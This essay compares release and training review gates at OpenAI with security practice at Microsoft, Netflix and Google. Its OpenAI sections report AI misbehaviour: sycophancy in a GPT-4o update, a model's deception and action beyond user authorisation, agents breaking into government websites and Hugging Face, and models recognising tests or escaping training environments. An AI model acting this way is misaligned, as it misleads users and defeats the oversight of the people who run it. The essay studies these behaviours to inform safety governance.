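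The automated results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, although it had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company gave the encouraging results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

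The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which treats the release as premature, reports that Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, later admitted that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using people's feedback.

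OpenAI then promised to treat deception, hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods), unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the user numbers looked good. Someone would have to explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch. The company also began adding flattery tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

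The testers were right, but it would be hard to run a company if any vague unease could stop a launch. Their doubts would have been more useful as a reason to delay for a few days of targeted testing. That might have produced examples of the model encouraging somebody's delusions, which executives would have found harder to set aside. The launch also shows the limits of using capability to trigger a review. An update to a chatbot's personality had little chance of meeting OpenAI's definition of severe risk, but it reached an enormous number of people, and OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

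### GPT-6.1 Astra: the launch that did not

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour. A more persistent agent may keep working on a task even when that means going beyond what its user has allowed. Testers had also found high levels of deception.

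The evidence was better than in the GPT-4o case because testers had looked for specific bad behaviour and found it. The GPT-4o testers had only an impression that something was wrong, and the user data was favourable.

OpenAI's standard for release had changed too. In April 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track general progress, and they didn't directly block launches. By September 2026, deception was one of the reasons it shelved a major model. The promise OpenAI made after GPT-4o may well have contributed to this. But OpenAI described its standard only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether an earlier model would have passed.

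Both decisions were made inside the company, and the public accounts don't identify who made them. In explaining the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI described what "we" decided. Jain spoke for the company about Astra, but under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on a covered release. Her statement therefore doesn't prove that the safety team used a veto.

Astra was a fairly easy test of the review because of its timing. OpenAI's September pause in training was already under way, and the company had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. Releasing a model known to have the same kind of problems would have been embarrassing. A refusal in a quieter month, with a competitor about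 to launch something better, would be stronger evidence that the review works.

### Moving the gate from release to training

On the day it shelved Astra, OpenAI also published the training guidelines mentioned in the table, in which it calls for safety documentation before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. OpenAI wants this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, but accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

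Review should start earlier because a model can now do damage long before release. It may break out of its test environment while researchers are still training it. Companies also use models to generate training data and grade other models' answers, so one model's faults can spread to its successors. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, the company wants to be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model and undo their effects.

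According to another Chinese report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the safety case should cover how researchers train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. The trainers should look for signs that the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour, which would make the test results misleading. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to reply before the case goes to senior leaders, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

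The dissent report answers the worry that a safety case is advocacy well. It gives somebody the job of disagreeing, so a critic doesn't have to volunteer and risk annoying colleagues. It will help less if its writer expects to report to the training team's boss next year.

OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a training run to be accountable for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. That may change their behaviour as much as the veto does, since research staff would then have their own reason to want a strong case. If staff don't acknowledge an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. If someone discovers a weakness that might invalidate the safety case, staff should follow a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

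The arrangement gives OpenAI's head of safety more formal power over training than over release. This is odd but makes some sense. A pause in training loses computing time and delays research, but customers haven't yet built anything on the model and no sales team has promised it to them. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them, so they show what the company intends but not yet how often anyone will say no.

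### What SB 53 adds

A company can legally break its own safety rules unless a law requires it to follow them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't set the standard a model must meet to pass review or give the safety team a veto.

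OpenAI's framework under the act, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model without further protection if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. An executive can still weaken the rules, but OpenAI must publish any material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

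An early dispute showed the limits of this. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the act by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and argued that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026). Parts of the wording are loose. For a model with a high level of hacking ability, the framework lists protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use. But it describes part of the danger as arising "in conjunction with" an ability to act alone for long periods, so readers could disagree about whether a model without that ability needs the protections.

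The act may therefore lead a developer's lawyers to prefer vague rules, because publishing a precise rule gives a prosecutor something precise to enforce. A $1 million penalty is small next to the revenue from a major model, so the act probably has more effect through publicity and by giving employees a public text to cite when an executive wants to skip a step.

### When a gate is worth its cost

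Gates are most justified when harm is rare, severe and irreversible. Companies usually learn from small mistakes, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, but they can't learn that way from a model that helps someone start an epidemic. OpenAI's rules reflect this. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company tracks a danger only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gate delays 50 launches a year by a week each, and that each delay costs $2 million, for a total of $100 million a year. Suppose it would also prevent half of all disasters costing $200 billion. The gate then pays for itself if the chance of such a disaster is at least 0.1% a year. No company has enough experience to tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.01%, and at 0.01% the gate would cost ten times what it saves on average. So people can look at the same record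 of safe launches and disagree about whether the delays were worthwhile.

A gate also gives outsiders a rule they can check. An auditor can ask to see the report, the decision and the date, but will struggle to tell whether executives took informal advice seriously. The watchdog could complain about GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published what it would do.

One objection to a gate before release is that it finds problems too late, when the company has already paid for the training and a fault in the model's character may be expensive to remove. OpenAI's training guidelines partly address this by moving the argument to an earlier point, when changing course is cheaper. But some dangers depend on who will use the model and what it will connect to, which perhaps nobody knows during training. An early gate therefore can't replace the later one, and a company with both has to pay for two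 reviews.

Deadline pressure is harder to counter. Reviewers know the consequences of a delay, and they may start to look for reasons to approve. It helps to count review time from the day the evidence is complete, and to have a rule that an unanswered question stops the launch. Neither measure will protect reviewers if the chief executive has the final decision and is determined to ship.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that the company can change the standard a release has to meet. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed remedies across society. The revised framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor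 releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It can do so only if it acknowledges the change publicly, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

The rule for Critical models has a similar weakness. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate protections, but it writes the specification itself, so the halt ends when OpenAI is satisfied. In July 2026, after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, experts told Fortune (2026) that the company might already have passed its own red line. The following month, OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold but allowed some work on Astra to continue under stricter security. That decision may have been reasonable, and it doesn't clearly break the rule.

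Defenders of gates can reply that lowering a written standard at least leaves a record, and that the law can restore what a company removes. Harmful manipulation returned as a risk category in the governance framework that OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, but in a weaker form. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, so there is still no firm pass mark for this risk.

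## How Microsoft made security review compulsory

Most AI developers' release rules are only a few years old, so nobody knows how well they'll last. Microsoft has had a compulsory security review since 2004. Its security staff began as advisers who couldn't stop a release, then gained the power to delay nearly every product the company sold. In 2024, a US government board found Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

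### From advice to a halt

In early 2000 Microsoft set up a small group called the Secure Windows Initiative. Michael Howard, a member, described it in *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (2000) as a central consulting team for many products. At first, two or three people were supposed to review all the code in Windows and report the security bugs for others to fix. Steve Lipner, who took charge of the group in 2001, calls this "a completely naive approach" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*.

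The group turned to training and advising the product teams. In a collection of memories that Microsoft published in 2022, Howard recalls that this worked well but didn't scale. Developers kept asking the same questions, so he and a colleague wrote a book to answer them.

Code Red, a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers), appeared in July 2001. It infected more than 300,000 Windows machines in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. Another worm, Nimda, followed, and some customers began to reconsider using Microsoft's web server. So many people called for help that the company bused engineers to its support centre, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Untold Story Behind Security Development Lifecycle*.

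That autumn, the team building .NET, Microsoft's new platform for running programs, stopped all other work to look for security flaws. Lipner's group wanted to do the same with Windows. Glenn Pittaway, a Microsoft security director, told SecurityWeek that people initially thought this was "a ridiculous idea", because Windows had about 9,000 staff. But the .NET halt had gone well and gave the group a plan to copy. In Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner says that in December 2001 fairly senior managers approved the Windows halt.

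Bill Gates sent his Trustworthy Computing memo to all employees the following month. He wanted products as reliable and secure as electricity, water and telephone services. Howard had recently spent two hours explaining software flaws to Gates, and another executive, Craig Mundie, had been preparing a company-wide initiative. The security staff already had a trial, a plan and a schedule when Gates gave his order, but Lipner doubts that every development group would have focused on security without it.

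In the last week of January 2002, about four people trained 8,500 Windows staff in a room that held 950. Development then stopped for February and March. Staff listed the ways an attacker might get in, reviewed code, tested attacks and turned off features that few people needed. A named developer had to sign off on every file. Sample code got the highest priority, because customers would copy its mistakes into their own programs. The halt took roughly 1,400 person-years of work. Teams such as SQL Server, Exchange and Office then held similar halts of one to two months each.

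Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that people don't talk about how chaotic it was. His group was only one step ahead of the developers it was teaching, and its methods for listing threats were "pretty awful". He thinks one of the biggest mistakes was trying to turn ordinary developers into penetration testers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, because most people aren't good at that work.

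### Making the review permanent

The halts came late in development, when design changes are expensive. Lipner's group wanted security work to start at the design stage of every product, and in 2004 it presented a plan for this to Microsoft's senior leaders. Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, said the company was going to do it and wouldn't discuss it any more. The plan, called the Security Development Lifecycle, became mandatory on 1 July.

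Getting executive support was "surprisingly easy in retrospect", according to the slides for Lipner's *The Security Development Lifecycle* (2010). Everyone understood what could go wrong, and the results of the halts had shown that the group could deliver. Howard puts more weight on rank, arguing in *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture* that big changes happen in a large software company only when the boss orders them.

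A safety team can copy the order of these steps, from a trial on one product to a temporary effort on the largest and then a permanent rule. But Lipner, like Gentry Lee at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, got his authority after very public failures. In Microsoft's case these were the worms, and a safety team can't choose when something similar will happen.

### The lifecycle, phase by phase

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes what a product team had to do. Training came first, with a refresher every year, because new graduates rarely knew how to write secure software.

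When a team started planning a product, it asked for a security adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy". The adviser stayed with the product until release and warned its managers if the security work fell behind. Involving an adviser from the start dealt with the problem of reviewers hearing about a project only just before launch.

During design, the team did threat modelling: it listed what an attacker might want, such as customers' messages, and every way to reach it. It then estimated how likely each attack was to do harm and chose a protection. Lipner and Howard's colleagues considered this the most valuable part of the lifecycle, although bug counts understate its value because they leave out the flaws it prevents. Designers also reduced what attackers could reach. Under a later rule, a feature stayed off by default if fewer than 80% of users needed it.

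While writing code, developers ran tools that scanned it for known kinds of mistake, such as writing more data to a block of memory than it can hold. They also used fuzzing, feeding a program malformed data to see whether it failed. Howard's *How Do They Do It?* adds that Microsoft banned dozens of common but risky programming functions from new code.

Once the product was complete enough for customers to try, the team held a security push, a shorter version of the 2002 halt. Developers reviewed the finished code again, including code carried over unchanged from earlier versions.

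The Final Security Review took place two to six months before the software was completed. The central security team, which was independent of the developers, asked whether the software was secure enough to release to customers. The product team filled in a questionnaire. Reviewers then rechecked bugs that developers had dismissed as harmless and tested whether newly discovered attacks on similar products would work on this one. Major products also went through penetration testing.

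After release, staff studied each reported flaw and asked which test or tool could have caught it. They used the answers to update the rules.

### Who had to comply, and how exceptions worked

In 2005 the lifecycle applied to software that handled personal or sensitive information, that organisations would use, or that connected to a network. Howard said this was about 90% of Microsoft's products (Naraine, 2005, *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*). Lipner and Howard's example of exempt software was a stand-alone game for very young children. By 2012 the lifecycle covered privacy as well as security, so exempting such a game no longer made much sense, and Microsoft required the lifecycle for anything aimed at children of 13 or younger.

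Microsoft published new requirements three months before they took effect. A product generally had to meet the requirements in force when it registered for review, but by release it also had to meet any that were more than a year old. This let product teams plan their schedules, although the security team could add a requirement at any time if a new threat appeared.

A team that couldn't meet a requirement had to ask its adviser for an exception, preferably long before the final review. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, from the 2012 edition of the rules, explains that the adviser could grant one if the overall risk was tolerable. The product then passed "with exceptions", and the team had to record these and fix them in the next release.

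If the adviser and the team couldn't agree, the product couldn't ship. The team had to fix the problem or take it to senior management. To take it to management, the two sides wrote a joint report on the risk and the business reason for accepting it, usually for the executive running that part of the business and the one responsible for security and privacy. A team that falsely claimed to be exempt failed the review immediately, and the same kind of executives were told.

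So the security team could block a release until somebody senior overruled it. That is weaker than a final veto but stronger than advice, because the product could not ship while the executives decided. One weakness was that an adviser who had helped a team for a year or more also certified its work, which comes close to self-review even with a separate central team.

### How the gate and the tools supported each other

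Microsoft eventually had more than 30,000 people in development jobs and deliberately kept its central security team small, so reviewers couldn't read everything at the end. They relied on a rule that the final review couldn't start until the product team had run the required tools and completed its threat models.

This made teams use the tools, and the results gave reviewers evidence they could check. Lipner and Howard thought that if penetration testing at the final review still found many flaws, earlier work had failed and the team should revisit it, not just patch what the testers had found.

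Lipner admits in his slides that the first version of the lifecycle was "pretty rough". It had tools for finding flaws but none to help product teams track their compliance or advisers support those teams. Microsoft later built both. In 2007 it also began updating the rules once a year instead of every six months, which left more time to build and test tools.

Some product teams complained that the rules were too centred on Windows, so Microsoft kept a single lifecycle but let the requirements vary by product. Other teams released new versions too often for a process built around long phases. According to Microsoft's *Appendix T*, these teams had to meet the most critical requirements in every short cycle of work, but could defer each of the others for up to six months, or longer with an exception. The later practice of DevSecOps extends this approach by building security checks into frequent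 automated releases.

Lipner seems to have taken such complaints seriously. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, he says his group didn't want to impose "needless mandates and needless uniformity". He advised any successor that a requirement imposed on 30,000 developers had better make a difference.

In *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software* (2019), Lipner credits much of the lifecycle's success to a security team that focused on enabling secure development instead of measuring compliance. He also credits developers' acceptance that security was critical. He is judging his own work, however. Teams using the tools also always faced a compulsory review, so Microsoft's experience doesn't show how many would have used them voluntarily.

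### Did it reduce the number of flaws?

Microsoft's evidence was the number of security bulletins, the notices it publishes when it fixes flaws. Microsoft gave these figures in 2004:

| Comparison | Period | Earlier bulletins | Later bulletins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 (critical or important only) | First 320 days after each release | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 15 months each side | 13 | 3 |
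| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 21 months each side | 7 | 1 |

Lipner and Howard's paper uses different periods for the same comparisons: a year after release for Windows, 24 months before and after for SQL Server, and 18 months for Exchange. Naraine reports the paper's Windows totals as 62 and 24. These are hard to reconcile with the earlier figures, because Windows Server 2003 would have had to receive another 15 serious bulletins in about six weeks. The paper's chart may cover a longer period than described, or count bulletins differently. Either way, the number of bulletins fell by more than 60%.

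A bigger problem with using these figures to defend the compulsory lifecycle is that all three products came out before July 2004. Windows Server 2003 had gone through most of the steps, and the two service packs had each had a security push. The counts are therefore evidence for the halts and the early reviews, but they don't show what the mandate added. Lipner and Howard wrote that it was too early for conclusive claims.

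Other changes could also have affected the bulletin counts. Microsoft moved to monthly updates in October 2003, according to a timeline in eWeek. One bulletin can fix several flaws, so grouping fixes together could have lowered the count without making the software any safer. Microsoft also graded the Windows 2000 bulletins retroactively, because it had no comparable severity scale when that product came out. On the other hand, the worms probably encouraged more people to look for flaws in Microsoft's software, which would have raised the later counts and made the improvement look smaller than it was.

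New software also tends to go longer before its first publicly exploitable flaw is found than between the next few, and *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) found that the difference was considerable. This doesn't undermine the Windows comparison, since both versions were new, but it makes early counts a poor guide to a product's whole life. Office 2003 had very few bulletins in its first two years, but Microsoft's *Securing Existing Code* acknowledges that attackers then developed methods the product's security work hadn't anticipated.

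I put more trust in results from running the same test on old and new versions. Dan Kaminsky, an outside researcher, fuzzed several versions of Office. By Lipner's account, he found 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 and 7 potential ones in Office 2010, a fall of 94%. But the lifecycle itself included fuzzing, so Microsoft's developers had spent years fixing the kind of flaw he was looking for.

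On this evidence, Microsoft's security work very likely made its software safer. It is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the final review, because the same products were also built with the training, tools and threat models.

### The 2023 break-in

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the hackers had a cryptographic key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in.

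Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but put it off. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open organisations' accounts as well. The State Department discovered the intrusion using access logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers on a premium plan. Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

The board, made up of government officials and private experts, concluded that the break-in was preventable. Other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and Microsoft had left an inaccurate public account of the cause uncorrected for months. The board said Microsoft's corporate culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management".

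The lifecycle may have worked as designed and still not prevented this. Lipner and Howard wanted to remove flaws from software before it shipped. An old key left in service isn't a coding mistake, and no new release prompts anyone to review it. The flaw that let a consumer key open business accounts is closer to what threat modeling should have found. Microsoft had extended the lifecycle to its cloud services, which it runs as well as writes, but gaps clearly remained in how it ran them. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reviewing public releases carefully while paying less attention to the models its own staff use.

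The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to take charge of security culture themselves, publish a plan with dates and hold senior officers to it. It also suggested that Microsoft consider giving security priority over new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements. The Windows division had gone further in 2002 and stopped development altogether.

Microsoft had already started the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. By April 2025 it had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers on the work for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 years of work, more than 20 times as much as the Windows halt. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* had earlier rejected the company's claim that this was the largest such effort in history, because this time Microsoft hadn't stopped developing its main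 products. The objection is fair as a point about priorities, since a company can hire many engineers without delaying a feature.

The latest results come from Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), which describes how AI has sped up both attacks and defense. Attackers use frontier models to find flaws and combine them into longer attacks, while Microsoft uses AI to detect and fix its weaknesses faster. Microsoft reports these results itself, and hours worked or flaws fixed don't show whether a break-in like the one in 2023 has become less likely.

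### How long a leader's mandate lasts

Microsoft still requires the Security Development Lifecycle for all its software, long after Gates and Ballmer, who mandated it, stopped running the company. The rule had its own staff, tools and update schedule, so it could continue without a chief executive's attention.

Their willingness to put security ahead of new products seems not to have lasted as long. If the board was right, it had faded by 2023 at the latest, though the compulsory review was still in force. In 2004 everyone making the decision remembered the worms, but later managers had to weigh a possible break-in against features that customers were asking for. The dangers had also moved to places the original rules didn't cover, and only a senior leader can insist on the time and money needed to extend a rule to a new part of the business.

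A safety team with a sympathetic chief executive should therefore ask for more than a compulsory review. It could ask that named executives decide each year which new activities the review should cover. It could also ask the company to publish dated commitments, as the board recommended to Microsoft, so that outsiders can complain when a later chief executive doesn't keep them.

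## Making the safe way the easiest way to ship

Microsoft designed its security lifecycle for products that took years to build, so a review a few months before release fitted into the schedule. Web companies may release new code dozens of times a day. No reviewer can keep up with that, so their security engineers needed another way to influence what shipped.

Jason Chan's *Security for High Velocity Engineering* describes how he changed his methods. He consulted for Microsoft when its Security Development Lifecycle was new, and in 2009 he took charge of security at VMware, which updated its online services once a month. Each update required 12 to 18 hours of downtime, 50 or 60 people in a room and a Word document of more than 100 pages. In 2011 he moved to Netflix, where engineers released code as many times in a morning as VMware did in a year. He quickly saw that Microsoft's methods wouldn't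 work there.

Engineers call this fast way of working DevOps, because the people who develop software also share responsibility for operating it. They release small changes often, and automated tests check each one. DevSecOps adds security to the same process. Security checks run whenever someone changes the code, the standard tools are set up to be safe by default, and monitoring continues after release. Reviewers still examine some changes, but most are released without waiting for review.

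### From gates to guardrails at Netflix

Netflix's application security team first worked like an in-house consultancy. According to tl;dr sec's *A Pragmatic Approach for Internal Security Partnerships*, a summary of a talk by team members Scott Behrens and Esha Kanekar, the team would pick an application at random, find a lot of bugs and send the manager a report, but often nobody fixed the bugs. Relations with developers became adversarial, and several security teams sent "high priority" requests at once, so developers couldn't tell which mattered most.

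Training every engineer in security looked like a poor investment, because engineers stayed only 18 to 24 months on average. Chan once met a woman whose chief technology officer wanted every engineer to think "security first". He told her he wanted almost the opposite. Netflix had hired its engineers to build a video service, and he thought his team should make the secure choice so easy that the engineers could concentrate on that work. He also knew that no company lets its security team grow as fast as the rest of the company, so helping engineers one at a time would never be enough.

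In 2013 he began describing the new approach as "guardrails, not gates". A gate stops a car until someone lets it through, while a guardrail keeps a moving car on the road. Netflix combined these guardrails with a "paved road" that teams were free to leave.

Chan described several of the tools in The Secure Developer's *Ep. #28, Developer Empathy with Jason Chan of Netflix*. Lemur supplies the certificates that programs use to communicate securely and renews them automatically, so expired certificates don't cause outages. Repokid manages each application's permissions on Amazon's cloud. A new application starts with the permissions most applications need, and Repokid notifies the developers before removing any that go unused. Travis McPeak, a Netflix security engineer, argues that working out these permissions by hand becomes impractical as applications get more complex and developers work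 faster. A third tool, Security Monkey, flags dangerous settings to security staff without blocking anyone's work.

The road also included a standard library for logging users in. It was more secure than what most teams would have written. It was also easier to debug and kept better records of who was using an application, so developers had good reasons to adopt it even if they never thought about security.

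### Building a paved road

A team that wants to copy Netflix should start with a need that many product teams share. In late 2011, Chan kept finding passwords and other secrets in Netflix's code. He didn't tell the developers to remove them, because he had nothing better to offer and expected each team to invent its own fix, which would probably be insecure and hard to support. His team first extended an existing encryption tool to store secrets, then persuaded developers to use it, and only afterwards began warning people about secrets in their code. Meanwhile, known flaws stayed in place. A safety team could accept that delay for a minor weakness in an internal tool, but not for a model that gives people instructions for making a weapon.

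Developers still have to read a page of instructions, so the next step is to build the protection into the default. Netflix did this with Wall-E, a gateway that handled logins for the applications behind it. *The Show Must Go On* (Hasnain, 2021) quotes Netflix's account that a team with no unusual security needs could have a new application ready for the internet in under ten minutes. Wall-E also removed enough risk to shorten the security review, which saved days or even weeks per application. Its builders couldn't force anyone to use it, but many developers adopted it for the speed and didn't care that its original purpose was security. tl;dr sec's *Securing Netflix at Scale, AWS PrivEsc Playground, Career Advice* includes another extract, in which the builders recommend a single road for developers over two to four "right-ish" ones.

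The team then has to measure adoption and check whether the tools help. Chan treats each tool's benefit as a hypothesis, for example that teams using the secrets store will leak fewer passwords. Netflix's software showed which applications used which protections, so security staff could start a meeting by praising what a team had already done and then suggest the next improvement. Adoption figures can make a tool look more effective than it is, because the first teams to use it may already have been careful.

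Some teams will have good reasons not to use the standard tools. At Netflix, a developer who didn't want to use Lemur had to get certificates elsewhere and take the blame if one expired. In a talk published by InfoQ, a Netflix engineer compared separate cloud accounts to a firebreak. A team that needs unusually broad permissions gets its own account, so a mistake there does less damage elsewhere. An AI safety team could give quick answers to product teams that use the standard tests and filters, and have those that build their own wait for closer review. The wait shouldn't be so long that people prefer to keep quiet about what they've built.

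The last step is to make part of the paved road compulsory. Chan resists this in general, since a paved road that everyone must use is just a requirement, and engineers who can leave it sometimes find something better. But he also compares Netflix's tools to a supermarket self-checkout, where most people can serve themselves but anyone buying alcohol has to talk to a member of staff. Teams can reasonably be given a choice when a mistake would hurt only them, but protection should be compulsory when one team's mistake could expose the weights of the company's best model. It is easier to require a tool once most teams use it, because by then its developers have fixed the worst faults and fewer people are left to object.

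### What Netflix's team couldn't automate

Behrens and Kanekar acknowledged that their risk scores were a bit arbitrary, that they had no easy way to tell existing partner teams about a new protection, and that they knew less about applications that didn't use the paved road. The last gap is serious because a team usually goes off the paved road to do something unusual, which is when mistakes are likely. The paved road therefore improved coverage of ordinary launches more than of unusual ones.

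Their team also reviewed every critical flaw from the previous three years. Standard login controls would have reduced 20% of the flaws from critical to high risk, and scanning for known weaknesses in outside software would have prevented or detected 12%. But neither automation nor self-service tools would have found 32% of the flaws. For those, security staff had to work directly with the developers and understand what they were building.

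A paved road isn't cheap either. Behrens saw Netflix's security staff grow from a handful to well over 100 people in 11 years, according to Semgrep's *Clint Collabs* (2024). Not all of them built tools, and Chan attributed about 40% of the growth during his time there to absorbing other teams. Even so, a company shouldn't choose an enabling strategy hoping to employ fewer safety staff.

### Does outside approval prevent failures?

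The best-known evidence against gates in software comes from DORA, a research group at Google Cloud. DORA (2019) asked technology workers how their organisations approved changes and how well they delivered software. People whose organisations required approval from a senior manager or an outside board were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It found support for the idea that extra approvals make failures more likely by leading teams to release larger batches less often.

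The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence than it seems. DORA sorted organisations using four measures, including how often they released and how long a change took to go live. Waiting for approval makes both worse, so the finding is partly built into the definition of performance. DORA also notes that organisations with fragile software may add approvals because things keep going wrong. The survey captured a single moment, so it can't separate cause from effect. DORA recruited respondents by asking people to pass the survey on, which favoured those already familiar with DevOps.

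The finding on failures is more relevant to a safety team, but it rests on the weakest measure, the change failure rate, which is the share of releases that need immediate repair. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), this rate consistently behaved like an outlier among DORA's measures, so DORA added a second measure of instability in 2024. The flattering GPT-4o update might have counted as a failure, because OpenAI withdrew it within days, but a harm that nobody noticed would not.

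*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, draws on records of more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes, which usually got more scrutiny. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year.

Firms send their riskiest work to the boards, so the higher failure rate for major changes doesn't show that review was useless. A board that never refuses may still make people prepare better. But a perfect approval record should worry anyone running a gate, because a board that understood nothing would have the same record.

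In the FCA's data, firms that frequently released small changes did better, in line with DORA's view. But firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year also did better, so long-standing oversight and good results can coexist. Judging by the averages, only about 30 firms took part, which is too few to tell which practices made the difference.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) used nearly 5,000 responses to sort teams into seven groups. Two groups, which together included 40% of respondents, were both faster and more stable than average. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. The data show that a team can have both, but another 15% of respondents were in stable teams that worked more slowly, and hurrying those teams might have made them less stable. DORA also found that using AI to write software was associated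 with faster delivery and more instability. AI developers use it heavily, so their reviewers can expect more changes and more failures.

Even DORA recommends some review. It advises teams to have colleagues check ordinary changes, use automated tests, and give high-risk changes extra scrutiny. It would keep approval boards for decisions such as whether getting to market sooner is worth the risk. A safety team can follow this advice and still believe that gates sometimes work.

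### Google's safe defaults

Google has stronger evidence for building protections in, because it can count the flaws they were meant to prevent. One common flaw is SQL injection, which can occur when a website builds a database request by joining its own text to something a user typed. An attacker can then type words that the database treats as a command. Google could train every developer to check what users type, but Kern (2025) explains in *Safe Coding* that the check that matters may be in a distant part of the program. If a risky function is called from hundreds of places, developers could forget the check for any of them.

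Google put each risky operation inside a library that its experts check thoroughly. The library's developers take full responsibility for using the operation safely, and other developers can use it only through the library. If their code passes the library text that might contain an attacker's command, the programming language's automatic checks reject the code before it can run. Kern reports that this approach has nearly eliminated SQL injection at Google, along with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another person's browser.

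Google protected Android, its phone operating system, by using the programming language Rust. C and C++ let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch, and attackers exploit this. Rust prevents most such mistakes automatically. A developer who needs a risky operation has to put it in a block marked "unsafe", which also shows reviewers where to look. This is a good model for handling exceptions to a paved road, because developers can leave it but everyone can see who did.

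Android's developers used memory-safe languages for new code instead of rewriting all their old code. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that this approach quickly reduces the risk of the whole system, because new code contains most of the flaws and people gradually find and fix the old ones. The share of Android's vulnerabilities that involved memory safety fell from 76% to 24% in six years, according to ThreatDown, a security company. It fell below 20% for the first time in 2025, according to nearly complete figures for the year in Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

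The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share didn't fall just because other kinds of flaw became more common. The same article quotes Google's estimate that Rust code has about a thousandth as many of these flaws per line as Android's C and C++. Developers had to withdraw Rust changes a quarter as often, and spent 25% less time reviewing them. So at Google the safer language was also quicker to ship, as a paved road needs to be if people are to choose it.

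These are Google's own figures, and its developers didn't choose at random which code to write in Rust. Simpler components or more skilled programmers could explain part of the difference in withdrawals and review time. They are much less likely to explain a thousandfold difference in flaws, because Rust is designed to prevent those flaws. It is harder to say whether phone users are safer overall. Guy Podjarny, who interviewed Chan, said that attackers move on to the gaps that remain.

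### Error budgets

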